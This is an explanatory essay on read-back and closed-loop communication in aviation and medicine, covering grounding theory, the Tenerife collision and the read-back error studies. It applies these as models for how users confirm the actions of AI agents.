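# Read-back and closed-loop communication in aviation and medicine as models for confirmation between users and AI agents

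## How do people check that an instruction has been understood?

In a read-back, the receiver of an instruction repeats its content to the sender, who can then correct any mistake before anyone acts. Pilots read instructions back to air traffic controllers over the radio. Nurses do the same with verbal orders, which are treatment orders that a doctor gives aloud, often by telephone, and someone else writes down. In a short example from the aviation magazine AVweb, a pilot reports ready for departure on Runway 14L. The controller answers, "Cessna 12345, Tower, hold short Runway 14L", which means the aircraft must stop before the runway. The pilot replies, "Cessna 12345, holding short Runway 14L."

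That reply is the read-back. The controller then does the hear-back, which means listening to the reply, comparing it with what he or she meant, and correcting any difference. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Radio and Interphone Communications* requires controllers to make sure that whatever a pilot reads back is correct. AVweb's *The Pilot's Lounge #9* adds that they must correct a read-back that is "incorrect, distorted, or incomplete". The duty covers instructions to wait as well as clearances, which are permissions for an aircraft to do one specified thing, such as follow a route, enter a runway or take off.

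The pilot might have answered "roger" instead. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) defines "roger" as "I have received all of your last transmission". Like a typical acknowledgement, it shows that a message arrived but not what the receiver understood. (The glossary is a little inconsistent here, because its entry for "acknowledge" includes understanding as well as receiving the message.) Acknowledgements are still useful. According to a note for controllers in *Pilot Acknowledgment/Read Back*, until the pilot acknowledges a new clearance, the controller cannot know whether the pilot will follow it or the previous one.

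In closed-loop communication, the sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms. Many clinical teams also have the receiver report when the task is done. For example, a nurse in a resuscitation repeats the drug and dose, hears the doctor say yes, gives the drug, and then calls out that it has been given. Skipping such checks can be fatal. A communication misunderstanding was a key causal factor in the Tenerife accident, which killed 583 people, according to *Resource booklet 4 Communication* (2021), a guide from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA.

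### Grounding

Pilots and nurses follow written rules for checking understanding, but people do much the same in ordinary conversation without such rules, and psychologists have a theory of why. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) argues that uttering the right sentence at the right time is not enough to add its content to the common ground, the beliefs that the parties share and know that they share. In most earlier models of conversation, it was enough. In the paper's example, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not be listening, or he may hear "She's sleeping", think of Diane instead of Connie, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob then have different beliefs about what they share, and later misunderstandings build on this one.

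Clark and Schaefer argue that speaker and listener work together until they meet a grounding criterion, which means that both believe the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This joint work, called grounding, has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it or asks for a repair.

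*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) quotes a recorded conversation that contains a complete closed loop. A speaker gives a book's identification number, "F six two"; the listener repeats "F six two"; the speaker says "yes"; and the listener says thank you. Neither had been trained to do this. The paper also cites an earlier study of British directory enquiries, in which callers repeated the telephone number word for word over 70% of the time. Repetition also exposes errors. In another example, a man gives his address as "forty-nine Skipton Place", hears "forty-one" in return, and corrects it by saying "nine". Read-back rules in the cockpit make this habit mandatory, so that it doesn't depend on how careful each person is.

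If a message needs a reply to show that it got through, the reply would seem to need one too, without end. In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, the computer scientist David Traum cites a proof by Halpern and Moses that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief in a noisy environment. Roughly, whoever sends the last message cannot know that it arrived. Clark and Schaefer's answer is that each reply needs weaker evidence of understanding than the message before it. "F six two" needs a full repetition, the repetition needs only a "yes", and the "yes" needs only for the conversation to move on.

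Traum doubts that moving on is enough to show understanding, because someone who never noticed the last remark will move on too. The same problem arises on the radio, where a controller may turn to the next aircraft whether they checked the read-back and found it correct or were not listening.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, imagines two people who arrange to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be sitting at the bar anyway and punctuality matters little, weak evidence is enough. By the same reasoning, pilots and controllers need strong evidence that a runway instruction has been understood.

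### Which evidence is the strongest?

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence that a listener can give, and they grade them "roughly from weakest to strongest":

1. Continued attention: the listener keeps listening and shows no sign of trouble.
2. The relevant next contribution: the listener answers the question or takes up the subject.
3. Acknowledgement: the listener nods or says "uh huh".
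4. Demonstration: the listener shows what he or she has taken the speaker to mean, for instance by a paraphrase.
5. Display: the listener repeats the speaker's words.

The ranking puts display, or verbatim repetition, on top, which is hard to defend. Clark and Schaefer themselves say that a paraphrase shows what the listener understands, while a verbatim repetition shows what the listener heard. They also distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing that the speaker said anything, noticing but not hearing properly, hearing correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. A perfect repetition is good evidence of correct hearing but not of understanding, since people can repeat a sentence in a language they do not speak. Traum likewise argues that demonstration, such as a paraphrase, is usually stronger evidence than display because it shows some understanding as well as perception.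 He adds that there is "not great evidence" for the ordering. Neither he nor Clark and Schaefer tested it in an experiment. Clark and Schaefer used casual British conversations that researchers had secretly taped in and around universities. These can show which kinds of evidence people use, but not which kind catches more errors.

One of those conversations supports Traum. A speaker asks who evaluates a property, and the other answers that it is the surveyor for the building society. The speaker replies that this was not his question and that he wanted to know who decides the price at which the property goes on the market. The answer demonstrated how the listener had understood "evaluates". If the listener had first repeated the question word for word, the speaker would have found nothing to correct.

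Display still has a clear advantage where the exact figure matters, as with an altitude, a dose or a telephone number, because a loose paraphrase can drop the item the speaker needs to check. Clark and Brennan observe that people repeat numbers, names and addresses word for word, but offer a description of their own ("Joe Wright you mean?") to confirm which person or object the other means. People often repeat numbers a few digits at a time because short-term memory is limited. A good read-back of an instruction will often need both the exact figures and some sign of what the receiver is going to do with them.

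### Seven ways an instruction can fail

Grounding theory covers hearing and understanding, but an instruction can also fail before or after those steps. The table lists seven kinds of failure, with an invented example of each.

| Failure | Example | Does repeating the words expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misheard words | A controller says "one three thousand" and the pilot hears "one zero thousand". | Yes, if the controller listens to the reply |
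| Words with two meanings | An American manager asks a British colleague to "table" a proposal, meaning to postpone it; the colleague puts it on today's agenda. | No |
| Details left unsaid | A doctor orders the next dose "at six" and means the evening; the nurse plans it for the morning. | No |
| An instruction that was itself wrong | A doctor orders 50 milligrams where the patient needs 5. | Sometimes, if it was a slip of the tongue |
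| The wrong recipient | Two aircraft have similar call signs, and the wrong one starts to climb. | Only if the reply includes the receiver's name |
| Understood and later forgotten | A pilot reads back "hold short", gets busy with a checklist and rolls onto the runway. | No |
| Understood and carried out wrongly | A nurse repeats "5 milligrams" and draws up 50. | No |

Repeating an instruction reliably catches mishearing but little else. It catches a wrong number, for example, only if someone compares the read-back with the original, a step called the hear-back.

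If an instruction is ambiguous or leaves out a detail, repeating it repeats the problem. "Next dose at six" can sound right to both a doctor who means the evening and a nurse who understands the morning. The nurse would reveal the difference by demonstrating how they understood it, for example by saying "so the morning shift gives it". Demonstration can sometimes expose a wrong instruction too. A doctor who hears "fifty milligrams" may notice nothing, but "fifty milligrams, so ten tablets" gives the doctor a second chance to notice the mistake.

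A Flight Safety Foundation briefing on the aviation safety site SKYbrary lists incorrect or inadequate instructions, advice or service from air traffic control as a causal factor in 33% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. The category also includes weather information and help in emergencies, so the share involving an actual wrong instruction is probably smaller. A sample of accidents cannot show how often controllers make such errors on ordinary flights. The main protection against a wrong instruction is a receiver who objects. The FAA glossary requires pilots to ask for an amended clearance if they think the one they are given would put the aircraft in jeopardy.

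Including the recipient's name in the reply helps reveal when the wrong person has taken an instruction. Under the FAA's *Radio Communications Phraseology and Techniques*, pilots must use their call sign whenever they acknowledge a message. This check can still fail when two aircraft have similar call signs. According to a passage from the FAA's manual for pilots that appears in *Radio Communications Phraseology*, controllers who know of similar call signs should stress the digits that differ, repeat the whole call sign, or ask one aircraft to use a different call sign temporarily. A pilot in doubt should ask for verification using the complete call sign.

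Forgetting and faulty execution happen after the loop has closed, so nothing said beforehand can reveal them. SKYbrary's *ATC Active Listening* advises controllers who suspect a misunderstanding after a correct read-back to concentrate on that aircraft before doing other tasks, which amounts to watching what it does. The extra report in clinical teams helps with forgetting, because the doctor notices when no report comes. It does less to catch faulty execution, because a nurse who drew up the wrong dose without realizing it will report in good faith that the drug has been given.

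### The user in the controller's seat

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that can use tools to take actions such as running commands, changing records or sending messages. If a user asks how to cancel a flight, an agent may cancel it rather than only give advice, as a plain chatbot would. Many agents have a confirmation step, where the agent shows the user something and waits for approval before it acts.

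When a user instructs an AI agent, the agent is in the position of the pilot or nurse, who carries out the instruction, and the user is in the position of the controller or doctor, who gives it. This holds even though the user may seem more like the pilot, as a human operating a machine. The user is therefore responsible for the hear-back, which means checking that what the agent reads back matches the instruction.

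Air traffic controllers are trained and required to check that an instruction has been understood, but most users have no such training or requirement. Well before language models, Traum warned that trying to force understanding through "dialogue box clicking" would not be enough in all cases. A click on "OK" is an acknowledgement in the strict sense, but it proves only that the box appeared and the user pressed the button.

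Pilots also have an authority that AI agents lack. The regulation quoted in the FAA's glossary makes the pilot "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft, and a pilot can refuse an instruction. Whether an agent objects to a mistaken request depends on how its developers built it and what information it has, so a user cannot count on an objection the way a controller can.

The medium changes which failures are likely. Clark and Brennan point out that written messages, unlike speech, stay available for review and can be revised before sending. Repetition is best at catching mishearing, which largely disappears when a user types to an agent, though typing errors remain. Mishearing returns when the user speaks. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, describe systems that begin to prepare an action while the user is still talking, and sometimes still correcting the request.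 They use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored record, a plan or a request that the system can execute. A read-back has to come before that boundary for the user's correction to arrive in time.

Repeating an instruction can leave misunderstandings undetected, which is a reason to prefer demonstration to display. If a user types "delete the old backups" and the agent answers "I will delete the old backups", the agent has displayed the request, but the user doesn't learn which backups it considers old. An agent can instead demonstrate its understanding with an action preview, a read-back that shows the exact action with its targets and values, such as deleting fourteen listed files, all from before March. A user who wanted to keep the February files can then see the problem.

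Even an accurate preview cannot confirm the result, because it comes before the action. Agents have deleted data that their users wanted to keep, and Xu and colleagues distinguish several steps at which an action can go wrong after the agent has turned the user's request into a plan. The agent may choose a tool but not run it, or run it without making the intended change. Even when the changed state has been observed, it may not be what the user wanted.

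## Why did the words used at Tenerife mislead, and what was changed afterwards?

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on the runway of Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, in Spain's Canary Islands. A KLM aircraft, from the Netherlands, had begun its take-off without permission while a Pan American (Pan Am) aircraft was still taxiing towards it. All 248 people on the KLM aircraft died, as did 335 of the 396 on the Pan Am aircraft. Less than forty seconds before the impact, KLM's first officer had read a clearance back to the tower with every figure correct.

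The KLM and Pan Am flights were diverted to Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife after a bomb closed the airport at Las Palmas, their destination. Diverted traffic filled the parking area at Los Rodeos and blocked the taxiway, so when Las Palmas reopened, the controllers sent both aircraft along the runway. KLM was to taxi to the far end and turn round, and Pan Am was to follow and leave by the third exit on its left. Then low cloud drifted over the runway. The controllers could see neither aircraft and the crews could not see each other, so everyone depended on the radio.

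### The last two minutes on the radio

A crew needed a route clearance, which set where to fly after take-off, and a separate take-off clearance, which allowed it to start rolling. KLM received only the route clearance, called an "ATC clearance" (for air traffic control) in the official Spanish transcript. The times below come from that transcript, as reproduced with notes in *The Final Eight Minutes* by the American television series NOVA.

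At 17:05:41.5, with KLM lined up at the end of the runway, the first officer warned the captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, that they had no ATC clearance yet. The captain replied that he knew and told him to ask. At 17:05:44.6, the first officer radioed that KLM was "now ready for takeoff and we're waiting for our ATC clearance". The second half was a request for a route clearance, but sources disagree about whether the first half also requested take-off clearance. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998) treat the call as a request for both in *Human Factors*, a case study of the accident, whereas the Spanish investigators held that nobody had asked the controller for a take-off clearance. The controller had good reason to hear only a request for the route clearance, because less than three minutes earlier he had told the crew to report when they were ready for it, and this sounded like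 that report. The crew, however, could take the tower's next message as an answer to both halves.

At 17:05:53.4, the controller told KLM "you are cleared to the Papa beacon", a navigation beacon, and to climb to flight level 90 (about 9,000 feet). He continued with "right turn after takeoff" and a heading to follow. He was describing the route to fly after takeoff, but the captain had just heard his first officer say that they were ready for takeoff, and now he heard "cleared" and "takeoff" in a single message. The first officer had also warned of only one missing clearance, so after this message they had every clearance that either man had said was missing.

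The first officer began his read-back at 17:06:09.6 and correctly repeated the beacon, flight level, heading and the bearing on which the heading would end. He left out his call sign, though the controller had just addressed the flight by the wrong number, 8705 instead of 4805. Then he added, "and we're now at takeoff". The transcript marks the last two words as uncertain, and McCreary and colleagues say he may have said "taking off".

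The first officer was still speaking when the captain released the brakes at 17:06:11.1 and, a second later, said "Let's go". The first officer therefore probably meant that the take-off was starting, though he died in the collision and nobody could ask him. The controller later said he took the first officer's words to mean that KLM was waiting at the take-off position. This was a natural reading. The Spanish, American and Dutch investigators already knew about the collision when they first heard the tower recording together, yet "no-one, or hardly anyone" understood that the aircraft was taking off, according to a footnote in the Spanish report, reproduced in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*.

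The KLM first officer gave a good read-back of the route clearance, but he ended by saying they were "at takeoff". The controller had said nothing about being "at takeoff", so he had nothing to compare those words with in the hear-back. In the terms of grounding theory, the first officer displayed the route and then demonstrated what the crew had taken the clearance to allow. His last few words were evidence of a misunderstanding, but they had two meanings. The controller took the one that fitted what he expected, and nobody asked what the first officer meant.

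At 17:06:18.2 the controller said "Okay". Almost two seconds later he added, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you", meaning that KLM should wait. On its own, "Okay" could be taken as approval of everything the first officer had just said, including his last phrase. The Spanish investigators estimated that the take-off had begun about six and a half seconds before the "Okay", so the word did not cause the captain to go, but it gave the crew one less reason to stop.

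In the pause after "Okay", Pan Am's first officer radioed that they were "still taxiing down the runway". According to McCreary and colleagues, his captain had remarked that KLM might mistake the route clearance for a take-off clearance. The controller was transmitting at the same moment, and the two signals produced a squeal in the KLM cockpit. Timings in the accident archive BAAA put the squeal at 17:06:19.4 to 17:06:22.1. It covered the controller's whole instruction to stand by, which ran from 17:06:20.1 to 17:06:21.8, so "Okay" was the last word addressed to KLM that came through clearly. Pan Am's call sign, at the end of its message, was almost clear, but the warning before it was not.

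The instruction to stand by was the only one that told KLM not to take off, and the only one in this exchange that KLM did not read back or acknowledge. The controller did not ask for an answer, and less than four seconds later he was talking to Pan Am.

In that call, at 17:06:25.5, the controller asked Pan Am to report when it had left the runway, and at 17:06:29.6 Pan Am answered, "we'll report when we're clear". (The FAA and NOVA copies of the transcript print 17:06:25.59 for the answer, which would put it in the middle of the question.) Both messages were audible in the KLM cockpit. They were routine for the controller and Pan Am, but to anyone listening on the KLM aircraft they meant that another 747 was ahead in the fog. The KLM flight engineer, who was listening, asked at 17:06:32.4, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain did not catch the question, so the flight engineer repeated it,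 naming Pan American. The captain believed that the runway was empty and answered with an emphatic *jawel*, a Dutch "yes" that unambiguously contradicts a negative question.

The flight engineer seems to have meant a warning, but he phrased it as a question, which could be answered without being treated as a warning. The aircraft collided at 17:06:47.4.

### The exit that everyone repeated

Pan Am should have been off the runway by then, or nearly so, but it was still there because of another exchange that the parties had checked carefully. The controller had told the crew to leave by the third exit on the left. Pan Am's first officer read back "Third to the left, okay". The captain thought he had heard "first", so the first officer asked again, stressing the word "third". The controller replied, "The third one, sir, one, two, three", and the crew counted along in Spanish.

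All of this confirmed the word "third" but not where to start counting. The four exits were called Charlie 1 to Charlie 4. According to NOVA's notes, Charlie 1 was a right-angled turn, and the crew was apparently unsure whether to count it. Charlie 3 would have required a turn of about 135 degrees, awkward in a 747, while Charlie 4 was much easier. At 17:05:40 one of the pilots was still wondering aloud how the controller was counting. They passed Charlie 3. Neither the crew nor the controller had said "Charlie 3", which would have settled the question.

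An exchange with KLM had gone better a few minutes earlier. The crew acknowledged an instruction to taxi to the end of the runway and turn back, then asked whether the tower wanted them to turn off at Charlie 1. The controller answered "Negative, negative" and repeated the instruction. Because the crew had named a particular exit, the controller could tell exactly what they had misunderstood.

### What the investigators blamed

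Spain's civil aviation authority, which led the investigation, concluded that the captain's actions were the fundamental cause. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) lists four: he took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and told his flight engineer emphatically that Pan Am had left it. The investigators also listed factors that might explain such mistakes in an experienced pilot, including mounting tension, the weather and overlapping transmissions. They added "inadequate language", meaning the first officer's "we are now at take-off" and the controller's "OK".

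Two of the report's four points against the captain are hard to reconcile with the rest of it. They say that he disobeyed the instruction to stand by and ignored Pan Am's first report, but he could have done so only if he heard these messages, and the squeal overlapped both. The investigators held that the squeal made the tower's message less clear but not unintelligible. McCreary and colleagues describe both messages as "barely intelligible". Philippe Domogala, a retired controller who for many years chaired the international federation of controllers' associations, considers the blocked transmission the key cause. Ladkin (2017), in *Runway Incursion .... Tenerife 40th Anniversary*, reports this view and finds it intuitively right, but admits that he has no reliable method for ranking causes.

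In its own comments, the Netherlands Aviation Safety Board (1979) agreed that the take-off was premature but traced it to a misunderstanding. According to the passage quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, this arose "from the mutual use of usual terminology" that people then misinterpreted. "Mutual" spreads the responsibility between cockpit and tower. The board also considered Pan Am's missed exit part of the cause, whereas the Spanish investigators thought it not very relevant, because Pan Am never claimed to have left the runway and twice said that it was still on it.

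National loyalty may explain some of this difference, since the controllers were Spanish and the KLM crew was Dutch. But the Spanish investigators called the words inadequate and the Dutch called them usual, and both could be right. If so, the ordinary way of talking on the radio was itself unsafe, and it would have remained a risk to other flights even if the captain had acted better.

The wording was one cause among several. Congestion put two aircraft on one runway, and cloud blocked the view. In clear weather, either crew or the tower could have seen the danger, and the misunderstanding would have been harmless. Visibility fell from 2 or 3 kilometres to 300 metres within twelve minutes, and Pan Am's crew saw KLM's aircraft only about nine and a half seconds before impact.

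Limits on working hours gave the captain a reason to hurry. Since December 1976, Dutch law had forbidden captains to extend their crew's working day, on pain of fines, imprisonment or loss of licence. The limit was too complicated for crews to calculate in the cockpit, and the captain had radioed Amsterdam from Tenerife to ask about his. He was told he would probably be all right if he took off before a certain time. The investigators thought that this uncertainty and the thickening cloud both put pressure on him to leave.

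Rank helps explain why nobody stopped the captain. He was KLM's chief flying instructor, according to SKYbrary's *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977*, and the investigators suspected that his prestige made it hard for the other two crew members to imagine him making such an error. McCreary and colleagues add that he had recently tested the first officer's flying and might do so again. They also borrow the organisational psychologist Karl Weick's idea that people under stress fall back on what they learned first or know best. In simulator training, the instructor plays the controller and issues the take-off clearance. On this theory, the captain, after more than ten years as an instructor, briefly gave himself permission to take off. The explanation is ingenious, but a single accident cannot test it. McCreary and colleagues go too far when they write that neither of the other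 men challenged the captain, since the flight engineer questioned him twice.

### Keeping one word for one permission

The Spanish investigators recommended exact compliance with clearances, standard and unequivocal language, and keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances, with enough time between a route clearance and a take-off clearance. The last recommendation changes the procedure so that the same mistake is harder to make, whereas the first two rely on people being more careful.

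The later rules follow the third recommendation closely. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global standards for flying, illustrates its radio phrases in the *Manual of Radiotelephony* (fourth edition, 2007). Under section 2.8.3.3, which a pilots' forum post reproduces (punkalouver, 2010, *Take off clearance*), controllers and pilots use "take-off" only when the tower gives or cancels a take-off clearance. At all other times they use "departure" or "airborne". The British manual, which members of the same forum quoted in February 2005 in *confusion take off talk*, has the same rule. It adds that a route clearance "is NOT an instruction to take-off or enter an active runway" and that the tower must give the take-off clearance separately from any other clearance. These texts show that the rule was in force in Britain by 2005 and at ICAO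 by 2010, but not when ICAO first adopted it. Domogala counts it among the changes that followed Tenerife, together with "line up and wait", which sends an aircraft onto the runway to stop there.

SKYbrary's *ICAO Phraseology Reference Guide* goes into more detail. It tells controllers to avoid "after take-off" and "prior to take-off", and requires pilots to read back any instruction to hold in full. Under these rules the Tenerife calls would have sounded roughly like this:

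| Said at Tenerife | Under the later rules |
| --- | --- |
| First officer: "ready for takeoff" | "ready for departure" |
| Tower, in the route clearance: "right turn after takeoff" | "right turn after departure" |
| First officer: "we're now at takeoff" | No use of "take-off", because the tower has not cleared it |
| Tower: "Stand by for takeoff" | "Hold position", which the crew must read back |

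The third row matters most. Once "take-off" is reserved for a single clearance, a controller who hears it at any other time can treat it as a warning without working out what the pilot means. The last row addresses a danger that got little attention at the time. An instruction to wait that contains "takeoff" can sound like permission to take off if only part of it gets through, and a squeal covered most of the one at Tenerife.

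Separating the two clearances deals with a different problem. The controller had approved a route, but the captain acted as if he had been cleared to take off. Similarly, a user who answers "looks good" to an AI agent's proposed plan may mean only that the plan is correct, but the agent may treat the answer as permission to start.

ICAO has since dealt with other ambiguous phrases in the same way. *Subtle Changes That Could Go Unnoticed*, from Malta's accident investigation bureau (BAAI), describes how "go ahead" was dropped. Controllers used it to invite a pilot to continue talking, but a pilot could take it as permission to move. ICAO recommended "proceed", "cleared" or "authorized" instead, depending on the kind of permission. Controllers now prompt a pilot whose message has broken off by saying only the aircraft's call sign.

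Some changes made after Tenerife did not involve wording. Airlines began training crews to question their captains, an approach called crew resource management. Ladkin also describes a device called Contran, which prevents the squeal by stopping two stations from transmitting at once. Some control units used it, but the airlines opposed it because of its cost, and no authority made it compulsory.

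### Did the new words reduce errors?

The case for the reserved word rests on reasoning from the accident. The investigators and the rule texts explain why the old wording was dangerous, and SKYbrary's *Standard Phraseology* calls non-standard phrases a frequent factor in accidents, but none compares how often crews mistook one clearance for the other before and after the change. McCreary and colleagues cite a 1990 FAA statement that more than 70% of reports to an anonymous safety reporting system involved problems in passing on information. That is a share of voluntary reports, so it cannot show whether misunderstandings were becoming rarer.

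Even with better records, it would be hard to compare runway safety fairly before and after the new wording. Runway collisions are too rare to show a trend, and crew training changed in the same years as the wording. Collisions have continued, including at Los Angeles in 1991 and at Tokyo's Haneda airport in 2024, but two aircraft can end up on the same runway for reasons unrelated to the word "take-off".

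The reasoning behind reserving the word "takeoff" is still good, because the rule removes an ambiguity that contributed to the deaths of 583 people and requires only practice. It probably prevents some similar confusions, though nobody knows how many. It might not have stopped this captain, who released the brakes before his first officer had finished the read-back and may have taken "cleared" as enough. To measure how often pilots and controllers misunderstand each other, researchers need recordings of ordinary traffic, where they can also count the mistakes that hurt nobody.

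## How does the air traffic control read-back rule work, and how many errors does it catch?

In the early 1990s, researchers in the United States began counting misunderstandings in recordings of routine radio calls between pilots and controllers. Pilots read back fewer than one message in a hundred incorrectly, and controllers caught between half and nine-tenths of those errors, depending on the kind of traffic they handled. The figures reflect the rules that pilots and controllers worked under, which differ between countries.

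### The international rule and the American one

ICAO's rule is in Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. In its mid-2020s wording, crews must read back the safety-related parts of any clearance or instruction they receive by voice. Some items they must always read back:

- route clearances;
- anything that lets an aircraft onto a runway or keeps it off, such as a clearance to cross, land or take off, or an instruction to hold short;
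- the runway in use, levels, headings and speeds;
- altimeter settings (the air pressure a pilot enters so that the instrument shows the right height), transition levels (where pilots switch between local and standard pressure) and transponder codes (the four digits by which radar identifies an aircraft).

For other instructions, including many taxi instructions, a crew may acknowledge instead of reading them back, but the reply has to show that they have understood and will comply. The standard word for this is "wilco", and "roger" is not enough. The controller must listen to the read-back and correct any discrepancy at once.

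The American rule requires less of pilots than ICAO's. Under the FAA's manual for pilots, those in the air "should" read back altitudes, headings and runway assignments. On the ground, pilots must read back any instruction to hold short of a runway, and a controller who does not hear that read-back must ask for it. The controller's duty to check is much the same as under ICAO's rule. A pilot following the FAA's guidance can therefore answer a new altimeter setting with only a call sign, but that reply would not meet the requirement in a country that applies ICAO's list.

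The system was even looser when researchers made the American recordings. Controllers and pilots considered it good practice to read back key information, but pilots often answered "roger" or "good day" instead. The recordings therefore show how well a widespread habit worked, and a strict rule might produce different results.

### Counting errors on tape

The main counts of read-back errors come from Kim Cardosi and her colleagues at the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) used 47 hours of tape from eight centres that handle aircraft flying between airports. About half of the hours were busy and the rest moderately busy. A former controller and three pilots compared what the controller said with what the pilot repeated. They counted an error when the pilot repeated something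 different, such as a wrong number or direction, and a partial read-back when the pilot only left something out.

*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) applied the method to 48 hours of communications from ten airport towers, where controllers clear aircraft to land and take off. The third study, *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996), covered 48 hours of approach control, which handles arrivals and departures in the crowded airspace around airports. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts above them.

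| | En route | Tower | Approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages with instructions | 3,576 | 8,444 | 9,409 |
| Answered with a full read-back | 71% | 28% | 60% |
| Answered with a partial read-back | 12% | 37% | 26% |
| Read-back errors | 27 | 19 | 81 |
| Errors the controller missed | 3 | 7 | 32 |
| Share of errors caught | 89% | 63% | 60% |
| Missed errors per 10,000 messages | 8 | 8 | 34 |

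En route and tower controllers each missed roughly 8 errors per 10,000 messages. En route pilots made over three times as many errors per message as tower pilots, but en route controllers caught nearly all of them, while tower controllers missed more than a third. Approach control did worse than either, since pilots made errors most often there and controllers missed four in ten. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) reports that in a companion study of ground control, which directs taxiing aircraft, controllers corrected only half of the errors.

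These counts are small. If en route controllers had missed one more error, the share caught would have dropped from 89% to 85%, and the rate of missed errors would have risen from 8 to 11 per 10,000. Treating errors as independent, the 95% interval for the true catch rate is 71% to 98% for en route controllers (24 of 27 caught) and 38% to 84% for tower controllers (12 of 19). These ranges overlap, so the tapes are not enough to show that en route controllers were better at catching errors. Cardosi wrote that both studies contained too few errors to explain why controllers miss them.

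The tower's catch rate also depends on how one exchange is classified. In the tower data, a pilot told to cross Runway 29 Left read back 29 Right, and nobody corrected him. Cardosi left this out of the count as a slip of the tongue, because the aircraft had just landed on 29 Right. That is reasonable, but including it would lower the rate to 60%.

The missed errors were not all minor. An en route controller told a pilot to descend to "one two thousand", and the pilot read back that he was leaving 20,000 feet for "two thousand". The controller missed the error and next gave him the local altimeter setting. Another controller corrected the altimeter setting, the last item in a read-back, but missed that the pilot had also changed 200 knots to 300. In approach control, a pilot given a heading of 310 and a speed of 210 swapped the two numbers, and the controller did not notice.

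Controllers seemed to listen more closely for some items than others. On the approach tapes they caught 11 of 14 altitude errors and 16 of 21 radio frequency errors, but only 13 of 29 heading errors. (The report's text gives 55% as the share of heading errors that controllers corrected, but its table shows that this is the share they missed.) Pilots were also most accurate with altitudes, misreading 0.4% of them, compared with 1.1% of frequencies. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch altitude and frequency errors because they assign the same values repeatedly, which would make a wrong value stand out.

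There must have been more misunderstandings than read-back errors. In the towers, pilots answered 34% of messages with only an acknowledgement, such as "roger" or a click of the microphone button. A pilot who misheard a message and replied this way would leave no error on the tape. Each tape also covered only one position for an hour, so the analysts would miss any mistake a pilot made after switching to another frequency.

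Pilots who knew they were unsure usually asked for a repeat. They did so 51 times en route, 78 times in the towers and 127 times in approach control, in each setting more often than pilots made read-back errors. Cardosi treats every such request as an error averted. She also warns pilots against reading back what they think they heard and leaving the controller to catch any mistake. This habit is easy to fall into, and it makes the controller's check the only one.

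The FAA returned to the subject in 2009 with an analysis of 51 hours of en route recordings made in 2006. It did so because the studies of the 1990s had led to advice that controllers should send shorter messages, and no one had made a comprehensive count in more than ten years. The two sets of error rates can't be compared directly to see whether pilots had improved, because the error categories differ. Cardosi's definition of an error is narrow and excludes omissions. Her en route pilots gave partial read-backs to 12% of clearances but wrong ones to fewer than 1%, so a count that treated each missing item as an error could come out more than ten times higher on the same tapes. A higher rate could therefore reflect stricter counting and not worse pilots.

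### Long messages and fast speech

On the en route tapes, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up about 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the read-back errors. Cardosi counted each thing the pilot could get wrong as one piece, so "fly heading 090" has one and "turn left heading 090" has two, because the pilot could also turn right. The error rate was 0.4% for clearances with one piece, 0.7% with three, 1.4% with four and about 4% with five or more. Pilots asked for a repeat of the longest clearances, those with five or more pieces, almost as often as they read them back wrong. Cardosi recommended no more than four pieces in an unexpected message.

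Length mattered much less in the towers. Messages with eight items had the highest error rate, almost 2%, but messages with nine or more had no errors, even though pilots read back 80% of them in full or in part. Cardosi attributes this to tower instructions being more predictable. A pilot who knows the airport has often heard the same sequence before and can group several taxiways into one familiar route. The pilot may also have picked up much of the message from the recorded airport information or from instructions to other aircraft. The approach tapes fell in between. Messages with five or more items were 16% of the total and accounted for about a third of the errors, but the error rate was higher at five items than at six or at seven or more.

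Tapes alone are not enough to establish that length causes errors, because long clearances may also come at difficult moments. In an experiment described by the Flight Safety Foundation (1998), Judith Bürki-Cohen had airline pilots with at least 3,000 hours of flight time listen to recorded clearances over headsets and read them back, as the pilot handling the radio would. The more information a clearance contained, the more likely pilots were to read it back wrongly or incompletely or ask for a repeat. In a flight simulation that Cardosi and colleagues cite, pilots made more errors after one message with four commands than after two messages with two commands each. Controllers can therefore reduce errors by splitting the same instructions into shorter messages.

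The controller's speaking speed also matters. In another laboratory study, the same controller gave the same complex clearances at two speeds. Pilots made an error or asked for a repeat after 5% of instructions at 156 words a minute, a normal rate, and after 12% at 210 words a minute.

Pilots also hear what they expect. A tower controller told a crew to change to runway "one six left", pausing before and after the words "change runway", and the pilot read back "one six right". Controllers do too. They expect a correct read-back because nearly all of them are correct, and they are often already thinking about their next message while the pilot is talking. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise controllers to check the read-back against their written notes on the flight rather than relying on memory.

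### When the wrong aircraft answers

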